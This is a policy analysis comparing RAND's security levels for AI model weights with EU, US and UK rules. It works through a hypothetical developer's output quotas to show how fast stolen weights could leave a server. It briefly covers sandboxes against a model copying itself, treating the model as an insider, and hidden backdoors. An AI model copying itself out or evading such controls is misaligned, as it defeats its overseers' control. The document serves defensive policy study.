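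| Red-teaming | Frequent, as appropriate | Elite, well-funded outside team with employee credentials and access to the code | Softer |
| External review | Regular, where internal expertise is inadequate | Mandatory from SL2 | Softer |
| Changes to sensitive code | Security review of software that can reach the weights | Approval by at least two people | Two-person rule missing |
| Independent layers of defence | No rule | Two | Missing |
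| Suppliers | No rule | Security on a par with the company's own | Missing |

Where the Code is less strict than RAND, it usually names the same type of control but doesn't give a number. Appendix 4 calls for "regular" software updates, while RAND's SL3 allows two days for critical updates on personal devices and seven for production systems. Appendix 4 also requires a security team to watch for alerts and respond to breaches. RAND calls for a team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is more. Such numbers are partly arbitrary, as the disagreement among RAND's experts showed, but an official can check them quickly, while the meaning of "regular" is open to dispute.

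The RAND measures missing from Appendix 4 matter more than the missing numbers. At SL3, RAND assumes that attackers may have a stolen employee account or know of an unfixed software flaw, so it calls for a second layer of security and a second person to approve sensitive changes. Suppliers need comparable security because attackers could use them to get around the company's own. Appendix 4 also has no counterpart to RAND's monitoring for distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

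These omissions are less serious than they look in a table, because the Security Goal still covers OC3 attackers. A company that relies on a single barrier will struggle to explain how it would stop ten professionals with months to find one mistake. The AI Office can press that point without citing RAND, but it has to make the argument again for each company, which an explicit rule would have made unnecessary.

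Appendix 4 goes beyond SL3 in some places. It requires sandboxes, isolated environments that keep a running model from reaching other systems, to reduce the risk that the model copies itself elsewhere. It also requires checks of training data for tampering. RAND's report covers theft of the weights and deliberately excludes sabotage, so a company that fully reaches SL3 could still fail to meet parts of the Code.

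### A company that leaves out states

Ostrel, a hypothetical developer, is about to release a model more capable than any the public can download. The exemption for weaker models doesn't apply, so Ostrel must meet Commitment 6. Its Security Goal covers criminal groups and insiders but not states.

Ostrel's framework describes the security it plans for each tier of risk. Its Model Report states the goal, lists the defences and explains why they would hold against both groups. Ostrel chooses RAND for guidance and claims the SL3 goal. It keeps its encryption keys in a cloud provider's key management service instead of on a Trusted Platform Module, so it must also justify this substitute. It can cite RAND's SL2 benchmark, which accepts such a service. Ostrel also includes one report from an outside security firm.

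The AI Office could start with the two groups that Ostrel did name. Ostrel's goal falls short of the glossary's definitions if "criminal groups" means opportunists with a few thousand euros. Its insider plan also falls short if it deals only with disgruntled employees and ignores the model itself. The AI Office could raise either objection without judging how good Ostrel's defences are.

A harder objection is that the defences may not meet the goal. Suppose Ostrel lets 50 researchers run their own code on the server that holds the weights, and each may take out 1 gigabyte of results a month. RAND gives both figures as examples of a workable arrangement. The model takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would take a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, because such copies still perform well. That copy would take up 250 gigabytes.

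One dishonest researcher would need 250 months, or about 21 years, to remove that much. An outside group that had taken over all 50 accounts could remove 50 gigabytes a month and finish in five months. RAND also recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. On that assumption, the group would need to remove only 100 gigabytes and could finish in two months.

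Under the Code, outside attackers have "several months", so Ostrel's quotas protect poorly against the group, though they protect well against a lone insider. Ostrel might answer that its monitoring would detect 50 accounts using their full allowance, but it should then have test results to support this. Or it could cap total output per year at 1 percent of the size of the weights, another of RAND's examples. That cap, ten gigabytes a year, would keep even the smaller target out of reach for a decade. The AI Office would have based its objection to the quotas on the Security Goal and taken the method of calculation from RAND's report.

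Ostrel's case is most open to challenge on state attackers. The Code requires Ostrel to include the attackers it expects, given what its models can do. If Ostrel's risk assessment finds that the model could help carry out large cyberattacks, the AI Office can ask why no intelligence agency would want the model, since an OC4 operation costs much less than training a leading model.

Ostrel could respond by showing that its model is only slightly better than one a state could download, so a theft would gain the state little. It could also point out that the drafters dropped the March text's express duty concerning state attackers, and argue that "expected" requires actual signs of a threat. But under the preamble, companies are to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office would have the stronger argument if the developer were at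 the frontier, though a developer barely ahead of the free models could reasonably leave states out of the threats it plans for.

Even if the AI Office prevailed, it could not name a security level that Ostrel had to reach. Ostrel would rewrite its goal to include states, but the Code doesn't specify which state operations the company would have to withstand. Ostrel could choose a fairly modest one, and the two would then argue over whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

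The AI Office would also have no case based on RAND's benchmark alone. If Ostrel gave 150 people output-limited access, it would exceed RAND's ceiling of 100 without breaching the Code, but the excess would be a good reason to ask who these people are and why they all need access.

### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support, as CSET reported. All four were on the Commission's first list of signatories the following month, along with Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which includes Commitment 6. Meta must still meet the duty in Article 55 but cannot use the Code to show that it complies.

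The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Any fine must be based on the Act, because departing from the voluntary code is not an offence in itself. To fine Ostrel for lacking a registry of copies, the Commission would have to treat this as evidence of inadequate protection.

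*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI prepared for the date by setting out, at the end of July, how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Such an account shows what a company claims, but it does not replace the evidence in a Model Report.

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He considered them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Such requests are well suited to asking about a company's Security Goal, because the Code already requires companies to record their main risk decisions and produce those records on request.

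On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His remarks show that the Commission is willing to threaten its strongest remedy in public. But he was responding to what the agents had done, not to a theft of weights, so the remarks give little indication of how the Commission would judge a company's defences against thieves.

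Staffing may limit how much of the Code the AI Office can enforce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. A year earlier, the chairs had endorsed 100 for the AI Office's safety unit, though the two figures may not count the same staff. A small unit will probably find it easier to enforce requirements it can check by reading a company's documents, where it can spot a missing class of attacker or an unexplained substitute measure.

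Official interpretation could make the work easier. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released by its publications office in October, examines in detail Commitment 8 of the same chapter, on who within a company answers for systemic risk. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist. The same method would suit Commitment 6. The most useful points to settle there would be when a company should expect states to attack and how likely its defences must be to succeed.

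A harmonised European standard would have greater legal weight than either guidance or the Code, because companies that followed it would gain a presumption of conformity with the duties it covered. The standard could list measures or require an outcome, the same choice the Code's drafters faced. If it described attackers and required security that would probably stop them, it would restore the part of RAND's SL3 goal that the final Code left out.

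## RAND's levels in United States policy documents

None of the main federal texts on AI security requires a company to reach a RAND level. Two drafts from NIST, the federal standards agency, cite RAND's report in their endnotes. A January 2025 export rule contained several measures close to the SL3 benchmark, but the Commerce Department gave up enforcing it within four months. SL5 appears mostly in outside experts' advice to the government.

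### Citations in the NIST drafts

The first citation of RAND's report came within about two months, in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The agency's AI Safety Institute released the document for comment in July as voluntary guidance on preventing deliberate harm with powerful models, such as weapons development or cyberattacks. It recommended that developers assess the risk of theft separately for each kind of attacker, based on the attackers' "resources, motivations, tactics, and sophistication", and cited RAND in an endnote to that recommendation.

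The draft cited RAND as an example, so a developer could use RAND's five attacker classes or draw up its own list. The draft also gave more demanding advice, recommending that developers define "security goals and a timeline for achieving those goals" and that they adjust or halt development if the risk of theft exceeded their own limits.

Like RAND, the institute borrowed from companies. The July draft cited the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer, as examples of how to document threats.

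The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), cited RAND twice. One endnote again supported the advice on attackers, now worded "Consider possible threat actors' motivations and level of sophistication". The other supported a recommendation to adopt defences suited to AI models, such as protection against copying large amounts of data. The institute also added "two-party control systems" as an example of protection against insiders. RAND has a similar two-person rule for sensitive code at SL3.

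The institute softened its guidance in other respects. The objective had been to "Manage the risks of model theft", but the new heading ended with "if necessary". Security practices now had to match the risk only "to the extent possible". The draft that added the RAND citation also dropped the recommendation to define security goals and a timeline. Of the earlier recommendations, this was the one most like a RAND security goal, because it called for a company to state in advance what its security must achieve.

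An appendix to the second draft, on models that could help hackers, addresses which models need strong protection, a question RAND had left open. People who want a model for cyberattacks may be able to break in and take it, so the appendix suggests that developers consider whether their security would keep such people out, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". This usefully links a model's security to its capabilities, but it doesn't set a minimum, because the developer decides which attackers are relevant, from amateurs to RAND's OC5.

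The drafts rested partly on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online edition of part of the federal code. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Later that year, CAISI evaluated the performance and misuse resistance of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It had no reason to apply RAND's levels, because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

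### Export conditions close to SL3

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, was much more specific. It restricted exports of advanced chips and of the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A supplement set conditions for "validated end users", companies that BIS approves in advance to receive advanced chips for their data centres. If a company broke the conditions, BIS could withdraw its approval and deny it export licences.

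The supplement does not name RAND or set a numbered level, but several of its conditions resemble the SL3 benchmark.

| Subject | Export conditions, January 2025 | RAND's SL3 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that hold weights | Dedicated devices that no other organisation uses | Dedicated devices, not used for less secure work |
| Interfaces to the weights | Monitored output, capped at the rate each interface legitimately needs | Only interfaces that make copying hard, for example by limiting output |
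| Outside review | Annual certification by an accredited assessor | Accredited review, from SL2, plus an elite team that tries to break in |
| Insiders | An insider-threat programme; vetting of people with unescorted access to the data centre | Background checks on all employees; extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights |
| Investors | Checks for ownership or influence by China and certain other countries | Not until SL4 |

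The condition on output is the closest match. Limiting how fast data can leave a server is central to RAND's approach to protecting weights, and it is a more specialised defence than encryption or background checks, so this resemblance is better evidence of a shared origin than most. But the supplement gives no source for the idea, and BIS could have taken it from the same industry specialists who advised RAND.

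The BIS version was also looser. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined function, such as answering users' prompts. Slower interfaces could be more flexible. For a 1,000-gigabyte model, the six-month threshold is about 5.5 gigabytes a day. RAND's example limit for researchers who run their own code is 400 kilobytes an hour, or less than 10 megabytes a day, which is more than 500 times slower. However, BIS also required operators to cap each interface at the rate needed for its legitimate work, and in practice that cap might have been far below the six-month threshold.

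Another weakness was that BIS applied the six-month test to each interface separately. Ten interfaces that would each take a year to leak the weights would all pass, yet a thief who controlled all ten could extract them in about five weeks. RAND advises operators to assume that a thief would take a compressed copy, but BIS didn't specify in the supplement whether they should. A copy a quarter of the original size would lower the limit to about 1.4 gigabytes a day.

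BIS and RAND both called for dedicated devices, but BIS meant devices that no other organisation used, while RAND meant devices that were not used for less secure work. An operator that ran its staff's email on the machine that held the weights would have met BIS's condition but not RAND's.

BIS's requirements on investors went further than SL3. BIS adapted its ownership checks from existing rules for contractors who handle classified information, so RAND's levels aren't needed to explain this part of the supplement. Some of the BIS conditions resembled SL3 and others resembled SL4, but they left out some SL3 measures, such as two-person approval of code changes. An operator could therefore have satisfied BIS without qualifying for any particular RAND level.

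The conditions also did not describe attackers in RAND's terms. Operators had to analyse the "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary", but they chose which adversary to consider. The vetting rules do show which states worried BIS, because they denied unescorted access to data centres to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

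BIS required operators to comply with all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had published in April 2024. This made voluntary advice a condition of receiving chips. BIS did not adopt RAND's SL3 benchmark in this way, though it could have done so with one sentence.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that this announcement was not a final rescission, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. One clause allowed companies to keep the most advanced weights in certain foreign facilities only if those facilities met the main security conditions by 15 January 2026. The requirement was still in the regulations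 when that date passed, but there was no prospect of it being enforced.

BIS has since formally repealed the rule, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The repeal was apparently part of an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, because Gayed describes an exemption for American companies in five countries that matches the one in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Morrison Foerster says the new rule covers remote access to advanced chips and the design and manufacture of advanced semiconductors. The most detailed federal conditions on protecting weights were therefore never tested in practice.

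### Standards for federal land and military data centres

In the same month, President Biden's administration tried a second way of imposing security duties. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), offered companies leases on federal land for data centres able to train the most advanced models. The leases would "require adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security" to protect property, including AI model weights.

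The clause required NIST and its AI Safety Institute to identify suitable existing standards after consulting the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The institute would also write security guidelines for training and running frontier models. The clause did not name RAND or specify a level. When identifying standards, officials could have chosen SL3 or SL4, and the lease would have contractually required the tenant to meet it. They could equally have decided that NIST's general catalogue of security controls was enough.

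Applicants also had to propose security measures in their bids for a site, which the agencies would weigh when choosing winners. Competition might have pushed companies towards stronger security than the standards required. But cybersecurity was one of 16 considerations, alongside financing, energy use and labour standards, so a bidder with ordinary defences and a strong construction plan could still have won.

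President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to Counsel Stack. On the same day, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which lists more than 90 near-term federal actions, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). One section calls for military and intelligence data centres to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and recommends that defence and intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST create new technical standards for them.

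The plan's description of attackers matches OC5, the class that SL5 is meant to stop. It is less exact than the EU Code's description of ten professionals with €1 million, because the plan gives no figures for staff, time or money. It also applies to a narrower set of buildings. Most commercial models run in ordinary data centres, and the section does not call for their operators to resist a foreign intelligence agency.

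Elsewhere in the plan, the White House recommended that agencies work with leading developers to protect AI innovations from hackers and insiders, but it set no security level. The plan only makes recommendations to agencies, so it does not bind companies. The new standards could bind companies that want military or intelligence contracts. The plan allows federally funded research centres to help write those standards, and RAND runs several such centres, so it could contribute. This is not evidence that the government has chosen RAND's levels.

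### Congress and the June 2026 order

In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress also told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks including insider threats, tampering and theft. Congress pointed the department to existing standards, including NIST's, but did not set a RAND level. The department can make the framework binding on developers by including it in contracts, but companies that sell nothing to the military are unaffected.

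The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill from June 2025, came closer to RAND's approach. It proposed that the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The NSA would identify the parts of an AI system, such as its weights, that would help an adversary most. It would also consider which "levels of security", if any, would require substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build AI systems in a highly secure government environment.

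RAND had made a similar distinction in 2024, when it judged that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. The bill's sponsors may have had that judgement in mind, but "levels of security" is also an ordinary phrase, and the bill did not number the levels. The proposed playbook would advise companies but not require them to follow the advice. It would be useful mainly because the NSA knows how states steal secrets, which RAND's researchers could only estimate from public sources and interviews.

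The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA the different task of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The agency's director makes that decision based on a classified assessment of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order as Executive Order 14409.

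The order gives the government a way to identify models that need special treatment, but it assigns them no security level. Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it leaves developers to decide how well to guard their weights. Its only clause on cybersecurity and insider risk concerns the terms of government access to a model, so it could require officials to protect a developer's model.

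The agencies had 60 days, until the start of August, to design this voluntary framework. They could have included a RAND level as a term for developers to agree to. The order rules out using the framework as a mandatory licence for releasing a model, so a developer that disliked the term could have declined to join.

### What state laws make developers disclose

California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not mention RAND's levels or specify how capable an attacker these practices should be able to stop.

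A developer can still bind itself under SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that it protects its weights at SL3 and knows that it doesn't, the state could act. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" security. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep RAND's levels out of a framework, even where the engineers are using them. Companies may also redact details to protect their security. This is reasonable for a network plan, but less so for the class of attacker they intend to stop.

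The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a somewhat stronger clause, which required developers to describe protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. That wording would have made it difficult for developers to plan only for amateurs, although "sophisticated" could describe either a criminal syndicate or an intelligence agency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and neither law sets a security level.

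### Proposals for reaching SL5

The most ambitious American use of RAND's scale is a proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report. Nevo asked the federal government to spend two to three years developing what AI companies would need to reach SL5. The essay appeared in a collection from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It covers sabotage and malicious changes to AI systems as well as theft, so its scope is wider than the 2024 report's.

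Nevo argues that companies won't make this investment on their own, partly because they compete with each other. A foreign state might also hide a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, and the backdoor would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

Nevo proposes creating "optionality" rather than asking the government to make SL5 compulsory. This means the country would have the tools to protect a model at SL5 if it later decided it had to. Agencies or companies could then adopt the tools voluntarily, or the government could offer incentives or impose a requirement. Nevo thinks developing the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

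The work would fall to many agencies, under the lead of the National Security Council and the White House science office:

- The NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would teach developers ways to audit their software, which at a leading company can run to billions of lines of code.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for methods to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended.
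- The government would help hardware makers use anti-tampering technology, some of which it has so far kept to itself.
- CISA and the defence agency that vets people for security clearances would design screening for AI staff, perhaps with changes to employment law, for which the nuclear industry offers a precedent.

The most direct use of RAND's scale is Nevo's request that CAISI and the departments of Defense and Energy study whether an extremely secure data centre, specified as "RAND Security Level 5", is feasible. Small pilot sites would follow, which could run finished models but not train them from scratch. The last step would be full-scale centres that the government owns and operates with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. Nevo estimates that these would cost tens of billions of dollars.

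If the agencies accepted this plan, SL5 would become a required level for a government building project, a much stronger form of adoption than in any federal text so far. The Action Plan's section on military data centres has a similar aim, but it leaves agencies to write their own standards. Nevo's essay is advice to the government and does not bind agencies. The shared interest in secure data centres does not prove that one document influenced the other, since both come from the same year and worry about foreign spies was widespread.

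Nevo suggests using the pilot sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out to need protection after training. By then, the weights will have spent months on less secure machines, a problem the essay does not resolve. If a foreign agency copied them during that time, moving the original to an SL5 building would protect only later versions. The option to move a model is therefore worth much less if the government waits for the model to prove dangerous, and the case for the pilots depends on accurately forecasting what a model will be able to do.

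The proposed timetable is also tight. RAND's five-year estimate from 2024 implies a date of about 2029, while a sprint of two to three years from 2025 would end in 2027 or 2028. More money and government help could explain the difference, but RAND's experts had not agreed that SL5 was achievable.

Nevo proposes a stronger test, in which the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. A private company can't easily find out whether its defences would stop a leading intelligence agency, because the red teams it can hire lack that agency's tools. The agencies would use secret software flaws, physical intrusion and deception of staff, and would also test what someone with an employee's credentials could do. The results would be direct evidence of whether a system meets the SL5 goal. However, the exercises would expose some of the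 agencies' methods, so officials might hold back their best techniques, and a system that survived could still fall to a real OC5 attacker.

A government that wants to require SL5 needs requirements precise enough to put in a contract, as well as a goal and a programme of research. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is an attempt to write those requirements. It fills a gap, because RAND had said that its own benchmarks were not a complete standard.

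The *SL5 Standard*'s title does not give it official force, but Congress could refer to it in a law, or an agency could make it a condition of a contract, a lease or an export approval, as BIS did with the NSA's information sheet. President Trump's order on frontier models came out the month after the standard and mentions neither it nor SL5. This omission is weak evidence of rejection, because the order deals mainly with access to models and the cyber defence of other systems. The standards that the Action Plan called for would be a more natural place to adopt the *SL5 Standard*.

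### Levels for research know-how

In July 2026, RAND added a second scale, for the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. They count 44 ways to steal such knowledge, compared with 38 for weights. Limits on a server's output offer little protection because a thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

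The main defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete technique. At ISL1 and ISL2, companies mostly extend ordinary security practices. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, separated networks, and controls on suppliers and insiders. The two highest levels could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would hinder researchers much more than locking down a server would, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other.

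Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive". They set out what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and let the company decide which insights deserve protection. A government that used the scale would have to make that decision itself or tell companies how to make it. This is harder for know-how than for weights, because an official can identify the file that contains a model but would struggle to list every valuable idea in a research department.

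The US export conditions of January 2025 put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the highest federal security category, together with model weights, about 18 months before RAND published its new scale. But BIS applied its special conditions on dedicated machines and limited output only to the weights. RAND's later work suggests that the techniques needed different treatment because an engineer could explain them to a competitor even if an approved data centre guarded its servers perfectly.

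The second scale also makes "RAND level 3" ambiguous in a contract. It could now mean SL3, ISL3 or both, so an agency would have to name the scale as well as the number.

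## RAND's levels in British and international guidance

British guidance tells AI developers to protect confidential model weights but does not specify how strong an attacker they must be able to stop. The main text, a voluntary code from January 2025, does not mention RAND or sort attackers by strength. Companies made a similar promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, nine days before RAND published its report, and it did not specify attacker strength either.

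### The British code's clause on weights

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for organisations that build or run AI systems, on topics from staff training to the secure deletion of old models. Under provision 5.4.2, developers "shall" give "proportionate protections" to any weights or training data that may need to stay secret.

"Shall" marks a requirement, but only for organisations that choose to follow the code. Those organisations should also ensure that their outside providers follow it, so customers can put some pressure on developers. A hospital buying a chatbot, for example, could ask the model's developer how it protects the weights, but the hospital would have little to judge the answer by because the glossary doesn't define "proportionate".

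Another provision lets system operators, the organisations that put a model to use, consider "the cost of implementation" and their own tolerance for risk when they choose security controls. A company that develops and runs a model counts as both developer and operator. RAND had kept its benchmarks prescriptive to limit this kind of discretion.

The UK government could have used RAND's report, which appeared two weeks into the government's consultation on a draft, held from 15 May to 9 August 2024. After the consultation, the government added provision 5.4.2. *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) says only that the provision recognises that training data and weights may be confidential. The sources listed beside the principle on protecting assets include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the software security group OWASP and companies such as Nvidia and Cisco, but not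 RAND. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that RAND prompted the provision.

### Why the code stays general

According to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, officials based the draft code on the NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The NCSC published the guidelines with the American cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners in November 2023, six months before RAND's final report. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. Like the code, the guidelines follow the stages of a system's life, and they align closely with NIST's framework for secure software development.

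In the consultation, 45 percent of respondents said the code gave enough detail and 32 percent said it did not. The UK government called the 45 percent a majority, although it was less than half, and moved the extra detail that many respondents wanted into a separate guide because it "did not want to make it prescriptive". It also removed fixed time periods from the provisions on staff training. It shortened the section on security testing after some respondents called it too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming.

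These are reasons to avoid RAND's benchmarks, which are full of numbers, but they are much weaker reasons to avoid a RAND security goal. The government could have named the attackers that developers of valuable models should expect and let the developers choose how to defend against them, much as the EU drafters did in March 2025.

The code's breadth better explains why it does not specify attackers, since it applies to a local council's chatbot as well as to the most advanced models. The security team in RAND's SL3 benchmark would be far too large for most of the organisations the code covers. Respondents had already warned that the skills needed to follow the code as drafted might not be available on the market.

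### A baseline and a scale of attackers

The government's separate *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* illustrates what "proportionate" might mean in practice with four cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large language model, and a small organisation that releases an open model. The government commissioned the guide from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and officials reviewed each version.

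For provision 5.4.2, the guide refers back to its general advice on sensitive data, which is that developers should encrypt the data, restrict access to authorised staff, and set up automatic alerts for unusual access. The company selling its own language model should also keep the weights in a separate, isolated enclave. Sotiropoulos takes the enclave measure from *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the American-led information sheet that BIS later made a condition of chip exports. In Britain the same advice is only an example, and developers may meet the code in other ways.

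New Zealand's NCSC (2024) posted that information sheet in April, about six weeks before RAND's final report. The NCSC's summary warns that advanced attackers often combine several methods to get through layered defences. RAND's interim report was already public by then, but the British guide's use of an enclave is not evidence that its author used RAND's levels.

Suppose two companies sell access to their own language models, one weaker than models the public can download and the other a frontier model that can find unknown software flaws. Both companies fit the guide's third case, so they receive the same advice. On RAND's scale, the first company might reasonably settle for SL2. The second would have to consider whether ten professionals with $1 million could steal its weights, and then whether an intelligence agency could. The second company might take the word "proportionate" to mean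 it needs stronger defences than the first, but the guide gives no way to tell how much stronger.

The code's advice on threats is organised by technique, which limits it in a similar way. It recommends that developers plan for attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (using a model's answers to infer what was in that data). The difficulty of an attack depends partly on who attempts it. Bribery, for example, is a serious threat from RAND's third attacker class but not from the two weakest. A company that works only from a list of techniques can treat bribery as dealt with after a short training course, without asking how its staff would respond to a syndicate with a large budget.

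The guide and RAND's report also deal with different harms. Sotiropoulos lists intellectual property theft, exposure of confidential information and breaches of regulation among the dangers of poorly protected weights. He treats misuse of AI models as outside the guide's scope, although he notes that good security helps to prevent it. RAND created its levels largely because thieves might misuse a model. Sotiropoulos therefore seems to have left RAND out of his advice on weights because the guide has a different purpose, rather than because he rejected RAND's scale.

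For most organisations, the baseline is the better choice. A fraud-detection model at a medium-sized software company is unlikely to attract an intelligence agency, and encryption and access controls will stop most of the attackers it does attract. A government could also combine the two designs, since SL1 and SL2 consist of much the same ordinary good practice as the baseline, by keeping the baseline for everyone and setting attacker levels for the few developers whose models would be most dangerous if stolen.

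### From the British code to an ETSI standard

The UK government wanted its code to become an international standard. In its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it announced that it would submit the code and guide to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and an accompanying guide, TR 104 128. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, ETSI's standards are free and its process is usually fast.

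ETSI's specification builds on the British code, so it starts with the same duty of proportionate protection and no scale of attackers. It is voluntary and does not by itself carry the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would have under the EU's AI Act. The British government promised to update its own code and guide to mirror ETSI's versions, so if ETSI's members added attacker levels to the standard, Britain would, under this plan, copy them into its code.

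RAND's levels would be easier to add to the rules for testing compliance. Sotiropoulos left out any method for verifying that an organisation meets the code, because standards bodies write such rules separately. Whoever writes them has to decide how hard a tester should try to break in. A tester with two days and public hacking tools roughly imitates an amateur, while a team with several months and a large budget is closer to a criminal syndicate. The writers could use RAND's attacker classes to make that choice without adding any controls to the code.

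### British research on protecting weights

The British text closest to RAND's subject is the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a request for information published on 29 January. It announced a research programme on protecting model weights and other sensitive assets, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC run jointly. AISI is the government body that tests advanced models, and the NCSC is Britain's cybersecurity authority.

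The request describes AI models as "increasingly attractive targets for sophisticated attackers" and puts weight theft first among the possible attacks. It does not mention RAND or set a level. "Sophisticated" could describe anyone from a criminal syndicate (OC3) to a top-priority state operation (OC5), so the phrase is too vague to match to one of RAND's attacker categories.

Several of the proposed research areas could help a company reach SL4 or SL5, the top two levels of RAND's scale. One is confidential computing, which RAND placed at SL4. Another is adapting to AI systems the "cross-domain solutions" that control how information flows between networks with different levels of trust. The programme may also study cryptographic limits on copying weights and better monitoring of the fast connections between AI chips. But the government says Britain already has extensive capabilities in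 trusted computing and cross-domain systems, so officials had reasons besides RAND's scale to choose these subjects.

The UK government particularly welcomed responses on how security products "can be evaluated, compared, and assured to a high standard". This is difficult unless products are tested against the same kind of attacker. Suppose one supplier hires two testers for a week and another hires ten for six months, and neither team manages to copy the weights. Both suppliers can report a successful test, although the second result is much stronger evidence. A buyer could compare the two products if both had to withstand an OC3 attack. The NCSC, like the NSA, could also describe state attackers better than RAND can.

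The programme was meant to lead to technical pilots, with structured evaluation in a controlled environment. In 2026 the government abolished DSIT, the department that launched the programme, and divided its responsibilities among three other departments.

Other recent British work deals mainly with attacks that use AI. The NCSC and AISI have published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI, according to a speaker in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This guidance helps organisations that may become targets, whereas RAND's report advises the developers who hold the models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) covers defending public services and preparing for incidents involving AI agents. It also promises support for "AI verification", which means checking developers'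 claims about how they built and tested their systems. Officials could extend this to claims about security, where "we meet the SL3 goal" would be much easier to check than "we apply proportionate protections".

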